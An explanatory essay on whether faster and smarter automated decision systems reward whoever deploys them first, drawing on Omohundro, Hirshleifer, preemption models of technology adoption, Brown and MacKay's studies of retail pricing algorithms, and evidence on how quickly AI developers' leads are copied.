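# Who gains from faster and smarter automated decisions, and how first-mover advantage spreads capable AI

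## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A decision system is software that chooses an action, such as setting a price, making a trade or an offer, or selecting a target, and carries it out or recommends it to a person. Stock traders and air-defence crews have used such software for decades. Progress in artificial intelligence now lets software make a wider range of choices well. Businesses now also use AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions towards a goal on someone's behalf.

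A common claim about where this leads has three steps:

1. Whoever first deploys a system that decides faster or better than its rivals' earns a large return.
2. Rivals must then match it, or lose trades, customers or battles.
3. Capable AI therefore spreads faster than anyone might choose.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A first deployer might earn little because copies appear within weeks. Rivals might lose some business but still find that matching the first deployer costs more than it saves. Everyone might have wanted quick adoption anyway, if the systems are cheap and safe.

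### Omohundro's version

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the claim in *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a post drawn from the preprint of a journal article. The article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), starts from the premise that military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. Omohundro argues that most software in 2013 behaved in ways programmers had fixed beforehand, and that anything new needed a person's decision, which limited the whole system to human speed. When the outcome of a contest depends on speed, whoever removes the need for that decision gains what he calls "a huge advantage".

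Omohundro gives four examples. Two are high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, and auction sniping, which means bidding in the last moments of an auction. A third is missile defence, where the speed of a system such as Israel's Iron Dome can decide whether people live. The last is a business that runs itself. Omohundro describes a proposal for software that would rent out storage or computing power, take payment in bitcoin, and hire people for work it couldn't do through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Once such a business makes money, its owner can copy it for almost nothing, unlike a business full of employees. Omohundro expected "automated business arms races" to follow.

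*Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a later set of slides by Omohundro (2014), lists three ways to win an arms race (act faster, act smarter, be confusing) and applies them to military, cyber, business and investment contests. The slides also quote a 2010 US Air Force report describing "significant time-domain operational advantages" over enemies who plan and decide at human speed. The third step of the claim, that pressure to build quickly "may lead to faster deployment than would be otherwise desirable", appears most plainly in a short essay by Omohundro (2015) in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*.

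This argument relies on examples and doesn't measure how much anyone gained. It also conflates speed with intelligence. Trading programs and missile-defence systems are fast but narrow, and some are old. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American policy group, notes that the United States and other countries have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades, among them the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile system, all of which can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The need for speed explains why navies removed people from the decision, but it doesn't by itself explain why anyone would want a more intelligent machine, which may well react more slowly than a simple program.

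### Speed, quality and cost

A decision system can beat a rival's in three ways: it can decide sooner, choose better, or cost less for each decision.

Speed is most valuable where the first to act takes the whole prize. Suppose two resellers run software that watches a website for underpriced cameras. The program that clicks first gets the camera, whether it wins by a minute or a thousandth of a second. A reseller who makes the program ten times faster but still comes second gains nothing, and one who has been coming first can lose every camera to a rival who becomes slightly faster. By contrast, a hotel whose guests book weeks ahead would gain very little from changing its room rates every second instead of every hour.

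A quick decision is also worth more where quick action can follow it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says that logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. He expects AI to be adopted fastest in cyberwarfare.

Better decisions help most when there is time to think and when the result improves gradually with the quality of the choice. Iron Dome is an example of this as well as of the value of speed. In another extract from the preprint, *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), Omohundro works through the problem its designers faced. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and fly badly. Shooting at all of them would waste money and interceptors, so the control software has to compare the expected harm prevented with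 the $100,000 cost of an interception. To use invented figures, if interception works nine times in ten, shooting at a rocket with expected damage of $5 million prevents $4.5 million of damage on average, which easily justifies the cost. A rocket headed for an empty field, with expected damage of $1,000, would not be worth intercepting.

A system with limited computing power must trade speed against quality. Omohundro gives a formula for the computation needed to find the best possible action by brute force. If a system can receive S different inputs and take A different actions at each of N steps, the work grows as N × S^N × A^N. Ten inputs, ten actions and ten steps already require 10^21 operations. All real systems therefore approximate, and how rough the approximation should be depends on how much time the contest allows.

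Cost per decision matters when there are many decisions and each is worth little. Suppose a shop sells 50,000 products, an employee's time to reconsider one price costs $2, and a better price brings in 50 cents. Having employees reconsider prices would lose money. Software that does the same job for a cent makes all 50,000 decisions worth making, even if it takes all night and chooses slightly worse prices than the employee would. Omohundro's self-running business is another example, since most of its appeal is that a second copy costs so little.

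### Private and social return

A system's return to its owner can differ from its return to society as a whole. Economists call these the private return and the social return.

A farmer who has an accurate forecast of a dry summer by spring can plant a drought-tolerant crop and harvest more food than they otherwise would have. A grain trader who gets the same forecast an hour before the rest of the market can buy grain at the old price. The trader may earn far more than the farmer, but the trade produces no more grain, and the profit comes mainly from whoever sold too cheaply.

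*The Private and Social Value of Information*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971), showed how wide this gap can be. In the model, everyone is alike. Each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade promises of corn payable only in a good year or only in a bad one. A promise of one unit in a good year trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a promise of one unit in a bad year trades for 0.5.

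Now one person learns in secret that the year will be good. Bad-year promises are worthless, but nobody else knows it, so this person sells all 80 for 40 units of today's corn and spends the 40 on 133.3 good-year promises. The insider ends up with 333.3 units next year instead of 200. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have moved immediately and each person would have eaten the same 200 units. Hirshleifer concludes that the community should pay nothing for such a forecast.

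The answer changes somewhat when Hirshleifer adds production. He lets each person give up one unit of corn today to grow two and a half more for either a good year or a bad one. Without news, everyone prepares for the bad year, because bad-year corn fetches the higher price. If everyone hears that a good year is coming, they all switch, and each has 202.5 units instead of 200. An insider who alone hears the news has no reason to switch, because growing for the bad year and selling the harvest in advance to people who haven't heard the news earns more, leaving the insider with 337.5 units. Private news is therefore worth 137.5 extra units to the insider but adds no useful corn, whereas the 2.5 units that each person gains from public news are all additional useful corn.

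The model is deliberately simple, with identical people and a single future date. Hirshleifer also points out that an insider who has finished buying gains by spreading the news, and that producers who hear it in time can make better choices. The length of the lead therefore matters a good deal. A forecast that reaches farmers in spring can change what they plant, but an hour's head start in the grain market does not affect planting.

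Hirshleifer calls this kind of information foreknowledge. Everyone will eventually learn it, and its only private value is in having it early. A discovery, such as the properties of a material, stays unknown unless somebody investigates. The usual worry is that people invest too little in discoveries, rather than too much, because the inventor captures only part of the benefit. A decision system that is only faster gives its owner foreknowledge, or something close to it. One that finds a cheaper delivery route or a better diagnosis gives something closer to discovery. The "large return" in the first step of the claim could come from either kind of information, and a large private return is not evidence of a large social one.

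### First movers, followers and rents

The first mover is whoever deploys first. A fast follower waits for the first mover to show what works and then copies it quickly. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010) gives Microsoft as the standard example. A rent is profit above what an actor needs to stay in the business. If a delivery firm needs $10 million a year to cover its costs and satisfy its investors, and better routing software raises its income to $13 million, the extra $3 million is a rent for as long as it lasts.

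First-mover advantage is only the extra return an actor earns by deploying before its rivals, compared with what it would have earned by deploying later. A bank with excellent engineers may adopt a new system first and make a large profit, but it might have made nearly as much by waiting a year. In that case, most of the profit is due to its engineers. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery warn that confusing the benefits of ability with those of moving first is common throughout the research. They add that most studies measure market share because it is easy to observe, although profit is a more meaningful measure of reward. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed in 2023 comparing the pioneer with an estimate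 of how it would have done had it not gone first. This is the right comparison, but nobody can directly observe how the pioneer would have done.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever its rivals do. Strategic complementarity means that a rival's adoption raises an actor's own gain from adopting. The first concerns whether the gain is positive and the second whether it increases when rivals adopt, though people often treat them as one idea. The made-up figures below show a firm's gain from adopting, compared with not adopting, in millions of dollars.

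| Case | Rival has not adopted | Rival has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant, without complementarity | +5 | +2 |
| Complementarity, without dominance | −1 | +3 |
| Both | +2 | +5 |

In the top row, the firm adopts whatever its rival does, but has less to gain if the rival adopts too. Software that wins customers from slower competitors could work this way, because a rival's adoption leaves fewer slow competitors to win customers from, but the firm still does better with the software than without it. In the middle row, neither firm wants to adopt first, but if one does, the other has to follow. A firm assured that its rival will wait therefore waits too, whereas in the top row the same assurance makes adoption more tempting.

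Put this way, the first two steps of the claim amount to dominance, meaning that a firm gains by adopting whether or not its rivals have adopted. The claim that each firm's adoption gives others more reason to adopt also requires complementarity. Industry-wide adoption of a tool doesn't establish complementarity, because every firm might have bought the tool to cut its own costs, without considering its competitors.

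### Who moves first

Lieberman and Montgomery begin by asking what a first mover is first to do, a question that applies directly to AI. A company can be the first to create a technology, to sell a product that uses it, or to build up the market, and there is no reason to expect the same reward for each.

Two kinds of actor that matter for AI are the developer of a model and the firm that uses one to set prices, make trades or serve customers. A developer leads when it has a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, before other developers do. The firm would like to be the only user, but a developer that sells access usually wants as many customers as it can get, including the firm's competitors.

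The last kind is the state, which can lose far more than money. *Thinking About Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* (2015), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, describes past revolutions in warfare as a period of asymmetry followed by a rush of late adopters. Being first is "not always a lasting advantage", because the early costs can be prohibitive, but being last is almost always disastrous. In the terms of the table, a state may gain little by adopting if its rivals have not, but a great deal if they have. This complementarity could drive rapid adoption even where the first mover gains little.

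What a state has to be first at is also open to dispute. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre describes the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the side whose armed forces manage to put the technology to use. Scharre rejects the idea of an arms race in spending, since AI takes roughly 1% of the American defence budget. If Scharre is right about adoption, a country could have the best model in the world and still be a late mover.

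### Four views of what follows

People who agree that faster and smarter decisions are profitable disagree about who ends up better off. Some expect the first mover to earn large returns and keep them. Others think fast followers and customers take most of the gain, as copies appear and prices fall. A gloomier view is that every rival matches the first mover and the race uses up the gains. Some writers care less about how profits are divided, because they expect decisions to pass from people to machines whoever makes the money.

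## The view that the first to deploy earns large and lasting returns

A firm that deploys a better decision system than its rivals often profits from it for a while. The profit lasts only if rivals can't copy the system or wouldn't profit from copying it. Long before modern AI, economists and management scholars identified several ways this can happen, and some apply well to software.

### What keeps rivals behind

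In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery traced the benefits of moving first to three sources: technological leadership, control of scarce resources, and the costs buyers face when they change suppliers. They later added network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In their 2012 chapter, they recommend being suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism.

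A technological lead lasts if its owner can stop rivals from learning how the technology works. Patents do this in relatively few industries, while a head start and accumulated experience matter in many. Decision systems are well suited to secrecy because outsiders see the prices or trades but not the program that chose them. Firms also gain experience by using these systems. A lender that began using software to approve small-business loans three years ago now knows which of those borrowers repaid, and a lender starting today would need three years to collect similar records. But employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1985 work by Edwin Mansfield that found details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year of a product's introduction.

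Scarce resources can protect a first mover even when competitors know how its system works. A high-frequency trader might have space beside an exchange's computers. An AI developer might have reserved chips before competitors wanted them, or hold exclusive rights to data.

Switching costs protect the seller of a decision system more than the firm that uses one. A hospital that has trained its staff on one company's diagnostic software and connected its records to it will not change supplier for a slightly better product. A shop that uses software to set prices gains no such hold over its customers, who can compare prices as easily as before, and the shop may come to depend on the software company. Network effects also tend to favour the sellers of these systems, along with the owners of marketplaces. If AI agents do the buying and selling, buyers' agents will go where there are the most sellers,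 and sellers' agents where there are the most buyers.

There is some evidence that first-mover advantages can last even when a product is easy to copy. Almost anyone in the finance industry could start a money market fund, yet in a 1998 study by Richard Makadok the first fund of a given type had an average market share of 29.2%, against 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. Samsung, a closer parallel to AI developers, was repeatedly the first to sell a new generation of memory chips. It earned high profits while it had little competition and spent them on being first with the next generation.

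The evidence on profits is weaker. Lieberman and Montgomery report a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen in which pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that, because their costs were higher. A 12-year advantage would outlast a decision system that becomes obsolete in two years, but competitors also enter markets much sooner than they used to. Among 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

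Pioneers are also easy to overtake where technology improves quickly and customers agree about which product is better. Both conditions hold for many AI models, since most buyers prefer the model that makes fewer mistakes. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Pioneers that disappear often drop out of the data. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis searched the history of 36 product categories and found that 47% of pioneers had failed, although Lieberman and Montgomery dispute how they classified some firms. After almost forty years, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

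### When to adopt

These studies compare firms after they have made their decisions, whereas economic theory starts with a firm deciding when to buy a new technology while watching a rival that faces the same choice.

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, models two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. A firm that adopts before its rival can make substantial profits at the rival's expense, but a firm that waits may pay less, since the price of the technology and the cost of adjusting to it may fall. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Even when the firms are identical, they adopt at different times, so the technology spreads gradually.

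For example, suppose two firms each earn $5 million a year. If only one has a new decision system, that firm earns $14 million a year and its rival earns $2 million. If both have it, each earns $6 million. The system costs $100 million today, and its price falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year, to $82 million after one year and $37 million after five. Both firms discount future income at 10% a year, so $5 million a year forever is worth $50 million today.

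Each year a firm postpones the purchase, it gains 20% of the price from the price decline and 10% from keeping its money. It should wait until the extra annual income from the system reaches 30% of the price. Adopting first adds $9 million a year (14 minus 5), so the leader buys when the price has fallen to $30 million, after 6.0 years. Adopting second adds $4 million a year (6 minus 2), so the follower waits until the price is $13.3 million, after 10.1 years.

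For the four years in between, the leader earns seven times as much as its rival. In present value, after costs, the leader makes $53.7 million and the follower $43.3 million. Each would have made $50 million if nobody had invented the system. This is the simplest form of the view that first movers earn large returns, though the leader's gain of $3.7 million is smaller than the follower's loss of $6.7 million.

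The length of the lead depends on how fast the price falls. With fixed dates, the lead in years is the natural logarithm of 9/4, about 0.81, divided by the annual rate at which the price falls, where 9/4 is the ratio of the leader's extra income to the follower's. At 20% a year, the lead is 4.1 years. At a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would cut the price by 63% in the first year, the lead would be less than ten months. The leader would then end up with $56.3 million and the follower with $52.7 million, so both would be better off than without the system, and the follower would lose little by being second.

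### The fear of being second

The follower in the original example could get about $53.7 million instead of $43.3 million by adopting the day before the leader's planned date. Reinganum's model excludes this by fixing the dates. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study what happens when firms can respond to each other as they go along.

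Each firm now has a reason for preemption, which means adopting earlier than would otherwise be best to stop a rival from being first. If one plans to adopt just before year 6, the other would rather adopt slightly earlier, when the system is more expensive. The planned date keeps getting earlier until about year 1.4, when the price is still $75 million. Going first and going second are then both worth $33.8 million, so neither firm wants to move any earlier.

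The follower still waits until year 10.1, so the leader has the system to itself for more than eight years. But the leader paid so much to be early that it gained nothing over its rival, and each firm has $16.2 million less than it would have had without the technology. Anyone who compared the two firms in year 5 would probably conclude that moving first had been very profitable, because the leader was earning $14 million a year and the follower $2 million.

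This is the main objection to the view that first movers keep large returns, and it comes from the same kind of model that supports the view. A large prize for being first makes both firms compete for it, and in this case the cost of competing uses up the whole prize. The race can happen without strategic complementarity. A firm gains $9 million a year from adopting if its rival hasn't adopted and $4 million if it has, so each firm rushes to get the larger gain.

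Software is usually closer to the version without fixed dates, because a firm can often bring forward a launch once it hears of a rival's plans. Building a data centre or signing a five-year contract comes closer to fixing a date, provided the rival knows about it and can't move sooner.

Fudenberg and Tirole also find that returns become equal with two firms but need not with more. And if the gain from preemption is small enough, two firms can both wait and adopt together late. In the example, joint adoption would be best in year 17 and would leave each firm with $51.2 million. But a firm that expected its rival to wait until then could get $53.7 million by adopting alone in year 6, so the firms would not both wait.

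The assumption that the firms are identical matters a great deal. If one firm instead had better engineers and data, and the system always cost its rival twice as much, the rival would do worse by racing. It would end up with about $37.2 million if it adopted just before year 6, but $40.5 million if it let the stronger firm go first and followed in year 13.5. The stronger firm could therefore wait for its preferred date and would end up with $62.2 million.

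| Case | First adoption (year) | Second adoption (year) | First adopter, $ million | Other firm, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | – | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Dates fixed in advance | 6.0 | 10.1 | 53.7 | 43.3 |
| Dates not fixed | 1.4 | 10.1 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Both wait and adopt together | 17.0 | 17.0 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| System costs the rival twice as much | 6.0 | 13.5 | 62.2 | 40.5 |

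The strongest case for a lasting return is therefore a firm that deploys first because it is more capable than its rivals, when those rivals know it is more capable. Its profits would look like a reward for moving first, but a rival that copied only its timing would lose money.

### Faster prices at five online retailers

A lead can also last when a slower firm could match the leader's speed but earns more by staying slow. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that this can happen in online retail.

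They recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy medicine every hour from April 2018 to October 2019 at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, and labelled the retailers A to E in their results. Retailers A and B could change a price within an hour. Retailer C changed its prices once a day, early in the morning, and D and E changed theirs once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed the price of a product, A made 13% more price changes to that product than it otherwise would have, and B made 34% more. These estimates compare weeks in which D changed the price with weeks in which it could have but didn't, which makes it less likely that all three retailers were responding to the same news.

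The faster retailers charged less. For identical products, B charged 6.6% more than A on average, C 9.6% more, D 28% more and E 33% more. Brown and MacKay argue that this pattern may leave customers paying more at every retailer, even though quick retailers undercutting slow ones looks like vigorous competition.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example in which two shops would normally both charge $15 for a product, but one installs software that always charges $3 less than the other. If the shop without the software charges $15, its rival immediately charges $12, and if it cuts its price to $13, the rival drops to $10. Since it can't undercut its rival for more than a moment, it has little reason to keep its price low, and it might do best by charging $20 while the rival charges $17.

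In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm chooses its best response instead of applying a fixed discount. In their example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1.00 and earns 1.00.

Now one firm can respond instantly. Its best price is half the sum of 1 and its rival's price, so whenever the slower firm raises its price by 10 cents, the faster firm raises its own by 5. The slower firm therefore loses fewer customers from a price increase than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed. It does best by charging 1.50, and the faster firm responds with 1.25. The slower firm earns 1.13 and the faster firm 1.56. Both earn more than before, but the faster firm's profit rises by over four times as much, because it has the lower price and takes some of the other's customers.

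The slower firm would not gain by catching up. Brown and MacKay consider a milder case in which the faster firm can change its price twice in each period and its rival once. The faster firm then earns 1.21 and its rival 1.08, compared with 1.00 each when they set prices at the same moments. If the rival doubled its speed too, both would return to 1.00, so the rival would lose about 7% of its profit. This contradicts the second step of the common claim, that rivals must match a faster competitor.

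That result applies to firms that differ only in how often they change prices. A firm that responds automatically to its rival's price has also committed itself to a rule, at least until someone rewrites the program. Brown and MacKay show that if both firms do this, even very simple rules can keep prices at the level a cartel would set. In the example, each firm would charge 1.50 and earn 1.50. A slower firm that expected this outcome would have a strong reason to buy faster software. But the model also allows many other outcomes when both firms use such rules, so it doesn't predict that prices will reach the cartel level.

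To estimate how much the five retailers gained, Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to their data and compared it with a scenario in which all five set prices at the same time. Faster pricing raised average prices by 5.2% and the retailers' combined profits by 9.6%. Retailer A, the fastest, gained the most.

| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Estimated gain in profit |
|---|---|---|
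| A | Within an hour | 22.0% |
| B | Within an hour | 6.4% |
| C | Daily | 11.1% |
| D | Weekly | 4.5% |
| E | Weekly | 3.8% |

Gains didn't rise steadily with speed, since C did better than B. The benefit to customers from their purchases fell by 4.1%, while the combined welfare of customers and retailers fell by only 0.3%, so nearly all of the retailers' gain came at their customers' expense.

The price records are direct evidence, but the profit figures depend on the model. Brown and MacKay had no sales data, so they estimated market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They tested whether delivery costs could explain the price differences and concluded that these costs were not the main cause. The 22% compares A's profit with a world in which nobody was faster, not one in which A became fast a few years later, so it doesn't measure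 first-mover advantage.

The study gives reasons to expect differences in speed to persist. Some retailers have old computer systems designed for physical shops, and the slower retailers would probably have to reorganise how they work even if they had A's software. A large retailer can sometimes solve this problem by buying a company that has the technology. When Walmart bought Jet.com in 2016, news reports described Jet.com's pricing technology as a major benefit of the deal.

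### Using speed to raise a rival's prices

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, describe how the faster firm can do better still by combining a quick response with a long-lasting rule. In their model, the slower firm cares only about its current-period profit, which rules out the usual ways of sustaining a cartel.

Their worked example again has two firms without costs, but demand differs somewhat from the earlier example, so the profits can't be compared with those above. In ordinary competition, each firm charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. In a cartel, each would charge 2.00 and earn 1.00. The faster firm instead adopts a rule of charging 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and immediately switching to its most profitable price in response if the rival charges anything else.

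If the slower firm accepts, it earns 0.76. If it refuses, its best option is to charge 1.14. Its rival then charges 1.05, and the slower firm again earns 0.76, so it gains nothing by refusing. The faster firm earns 1.21, which is 61% more than in ordinary competition and 21% more than its share of the cartel's profit. Customers can end up worse off than under a cartel, because the slower firm charges more than the cartel price.

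The rule has to last because the faster firm will be tempted to break it. Once the slower firm has set its price at 2.15, the faster firm could earn about 1.43 for a short time by dropping its price to 1.38. But a slower firm that expected this would not charge 2.15. The faster firm makes the rule believable by leaving its software alone. Speed and a lasting rule each achieve little separately, since the faster firm earns 0.82 with speed alone and 0.76 with a lasting rule alone.

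The slower firm can end up charging more even if it doesn't know about the faster firm's rule. Brown and MacKay also simulate a slower firm that tries slightly different prices and keeps moving in whichever direction raises its profit. This firm learns to charge about 1.73 instead of 1.00 when its faster rival's price always rises and falls in proportion to its own. With ten slower rivals instead of one, the original scheme still raises prices 18% above the competitive level.

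This is probably the best theoretical case for a large return to a faster decision system, but it is still only theory. MacKay told WTOP that the research didn't explore which companies use the practice (*What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, 2026). Some of what the theory requires does exist. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Amazon estimates that it can detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours. The commission alleges that Amazon reacts to these changes automatically.

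The scheme also works only if the rival remains slow, and rivals can often buy speed. Brown and MacKay mention a company that offers online sellers a basic service that updates prices every hour and a premium one that responds to competitors within 90 seconds. A seller with the premium service has an advantage only over sellers who haven't bought it. Amazon's advantage would be harder to buy, since it depends on watching prices across the internet on a scale that few companies could afford.

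### AI developers that use their own models

Developers of AI models may have a further source of lasting advantage, because they use their models to help build the next ones. A developer with a better model gets better help writing code and running experiments, so it can improve its next model faster, and that model then gives it still better help. If this feedback is strong enough, a small lead might become impossible to close.

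The theory of patent races offers a precedent for this idea. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can shut out its rivals altogether. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader, for example by making a discovery the leader has missed. If it can't, it has little reason to keep spending on a race it expects to lose.

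Feedback alone does not make a lead longer in time. Suppose that one developer is three months ahead of another, and that each one's rate of progress depends only on how good its current model is. The second developer will then go through the same stages as the first, including the same acceleration, three months later. As progress accelerates, though, a three-month lead makes a larger difference in ability. It puts the first developer 19% ahead if some measure of ability doubles every year, and 100% ahead if it doubles every three months.

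The leader can lengthen its lead only if it has something that its rival won't have on reaching the same stage. It might use the income from its better model to buy more chips, or hire away the rival's researchers. The lead could also shrink if the leader sells access to its best model, because a competitor can use that model in its own research. Developers who want to keep that benefit to themselves therefore have a reason to delay release.

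How long a lead lasts also depends on which parts of the research AI takes over. AI could greatly speed up well-specified tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, while contributing little to the invention of new methods, which can let a developer overtake its rivals. As long as people invent most new methods, a developer with a weaker model can still find one first. If AI models take over that work too, the developer with the best model will also be best placed to invent new methods, and rivals will find it much harder to catch up.

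## The view that followers and customers take most of the gain

Inventors have usually received only a small part of what their inventions were worth. People who hold this view expect decision systems to follow the same pattern.

### What innovators kept in the past

The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers.

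Company accounts don't list these profits separately, so Nordhaus had to infer them. Suppose new methods save the economy an extra 2% of its output each year. If innovators kept half of each new saving, and imitators took away a fifth of that profit every year, profits from innovation would build up to about 5% of national output. He derived equations linking productivity growth to profits in this way, and fitted them to data on American businesses outside farming. He found extra profit of only about 0.19% a year of the value of the businesses' capital. He estimated that innovators kept around 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

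The inventor's share falls from 7% to about 2% because the inventor's income shrinks over time while the savings to society continue. For example, an invention that saves society $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. The inventor keeps $7 million a year at first, but this income shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year, so it is worth $23 million today, or 2.3% of the total.

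*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. The paper's analogy is an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold but profits only until other people learn the method and gold becomes almost as cheap as lead.

The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of very different innovations, from patented drugs to warehouse layouts that anyone could copy. If innovators kept all of the value from one innovation in a hundred and 1.2% from the rest, the average would still be about 2.2%. The estimate also doesn't separate pioneers from fast followers. And 2.2% can still be enough money to race for. If a technology is worth $10 trillion to society, its innovators would share $220 billion.

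### Who owns what the invention needs

The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a picture of a slice through the body. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead there within six years, and left the business about two years later. Hospitals needed training and quick repairs, and General Electric already had people selling and servicing X-ray machines.

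EMI is one of the cases in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), in which the economist David Teece asks why innovators often earn little while customers and imitators benefit. He argues that the outcome depends on how easy the invention is to copy and who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories, service staff or a trusted brand. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to build these assets or can hire them on good terms. If copying is easy, many firms soon have the invention, and the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that remain scarce.

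*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out the same framework with a third element, the dominant design, the version of a product that a market settles on. Before the market settles, a pioneer may invest heavily in a version that customers later reject. Afterwards, firms compete more on price, and complementary assets matter more.

This argument applies well to firms that all rent the same AI models. Suppose an accounting firm spends $200 to prepare a tax return and charges $210. The first firm to use AI cuts its cost to $120 and earns $90 on each return instead of $10. Then its competitors rent the same model, and the price falls to $130. Every firm is back to earning $10 per return, and clients save $80.

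One of these firms, however, has kept its clients' past returns in a form the software can read, so its cost falls to $100. It earns $30 on each return even after its competitors have adopted AI. A firm could gain a similar advantage by reorganising its work so that the software prepares every return and accountants check only the unusual ones. Its rivals would need longer to reorganise their offices than to rent the model, which takes an afternoon.

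Who gains also depends on how many developers sell a capable model. If only one had a model good enough for tax returns, it could charge the accountants nearly $80 a return and keep most of the gain. If several sold comparable models, the price would fall towards the cost of running them.

Moving first can still help a firm that uses its head start to buy complementary assets before their prices rise. Hirshleifer's 1971 article on the value of information gives the example of Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin and spent years in court defending his patent. Whitney could instead have speculated in land suited to cotton, since he knew before almost anyone else that its value would rise. An insurer that discovers how much an AI model can learn from old claims might likewise buy a smaller insurer for its records.

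### The advantages of moving second

A pioneer has to find out what a new system is good for. If it tries ten plausible uses at $1 million each and only two work, it spends $10 million. A fast follower that can see which two worked spends $2 million. The follower may also pay less for the system, as the second adopter did in the earlier example of a technology whose price fell by 20% a year.

The follower also has no early version to replace, while the first mover does. The Dutch historian Jan Romein described this problem in 1937 as the handicap of a head start. Romein had noticed that London still lit its streets with gas when other European capitals had switched to electricity. London had installed gas lamps early, and they still worked.

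Suppose a pioneer has a system that saves it $5 million a year. A new system would save $7 million a year and cost $25 million to install. At a 10% discount rate, the new system's savings are worth $70 million to a firm with no system, so it buys. The pioneer would gain only $20 million in extra savings, so it keeps its old system. The newcomer then has the better technology, but the pioneer isn't necessarily poorer. Its old system will save it another $50 million at no further cost, while the newcomer gains $45 million after paying for installation. The pioneer loses out if customers notice the difference and leave.

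The management scholars Costas Markides and Paul Geroski argue that large companies should often choose to wait before entering new markets. *Racing to be second* (2004) notes that big established companies rarely create radically new markets. Their book *Fast Second* (2004) argues that most of these companies have skills far better suited to scaling up markets that others have pioneered. Amazon followed this pattern even though it was a new company. Other booksellers were already selling online when it opened in 1995, and it won by building a much larger business and the warehouses to support it.

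This advice suits a company that already has customers and money, and can move quickly once it sees what works. A small firm that waits may find that a large one has taken the market. The evidence also consists mostly of case histories of new products, which resemble the sale of AI systems more than their use. If every hospital waits for another to discover which diagnostic software is reliable, none will find out. Where the advantages of moving second are large, AI may therefore spread more slowly than is best for everyone, the opposite of what the common claim about first movers implies.

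### How an AI lead leaks

Followers can catch up quickly only if they have something to copy. In May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the most capable models within months. Nuclear weapons are harder to copy because they require enriched uranium.

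Some techniques are well known because developers published them. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading developers now publish less, but rivals can still learn from a product which approach to pursue. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, along with a description of its training.

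Staff who change jobs also know about failed experiments, which developers rarely publish. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it. A company can use such a model without knowing how to train one. Open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, because few customers will pay much for a model that is no better than one they can download. As long as open-weight models are only months behind the best models, a developer can't charge a high price for a given level of ability for long.

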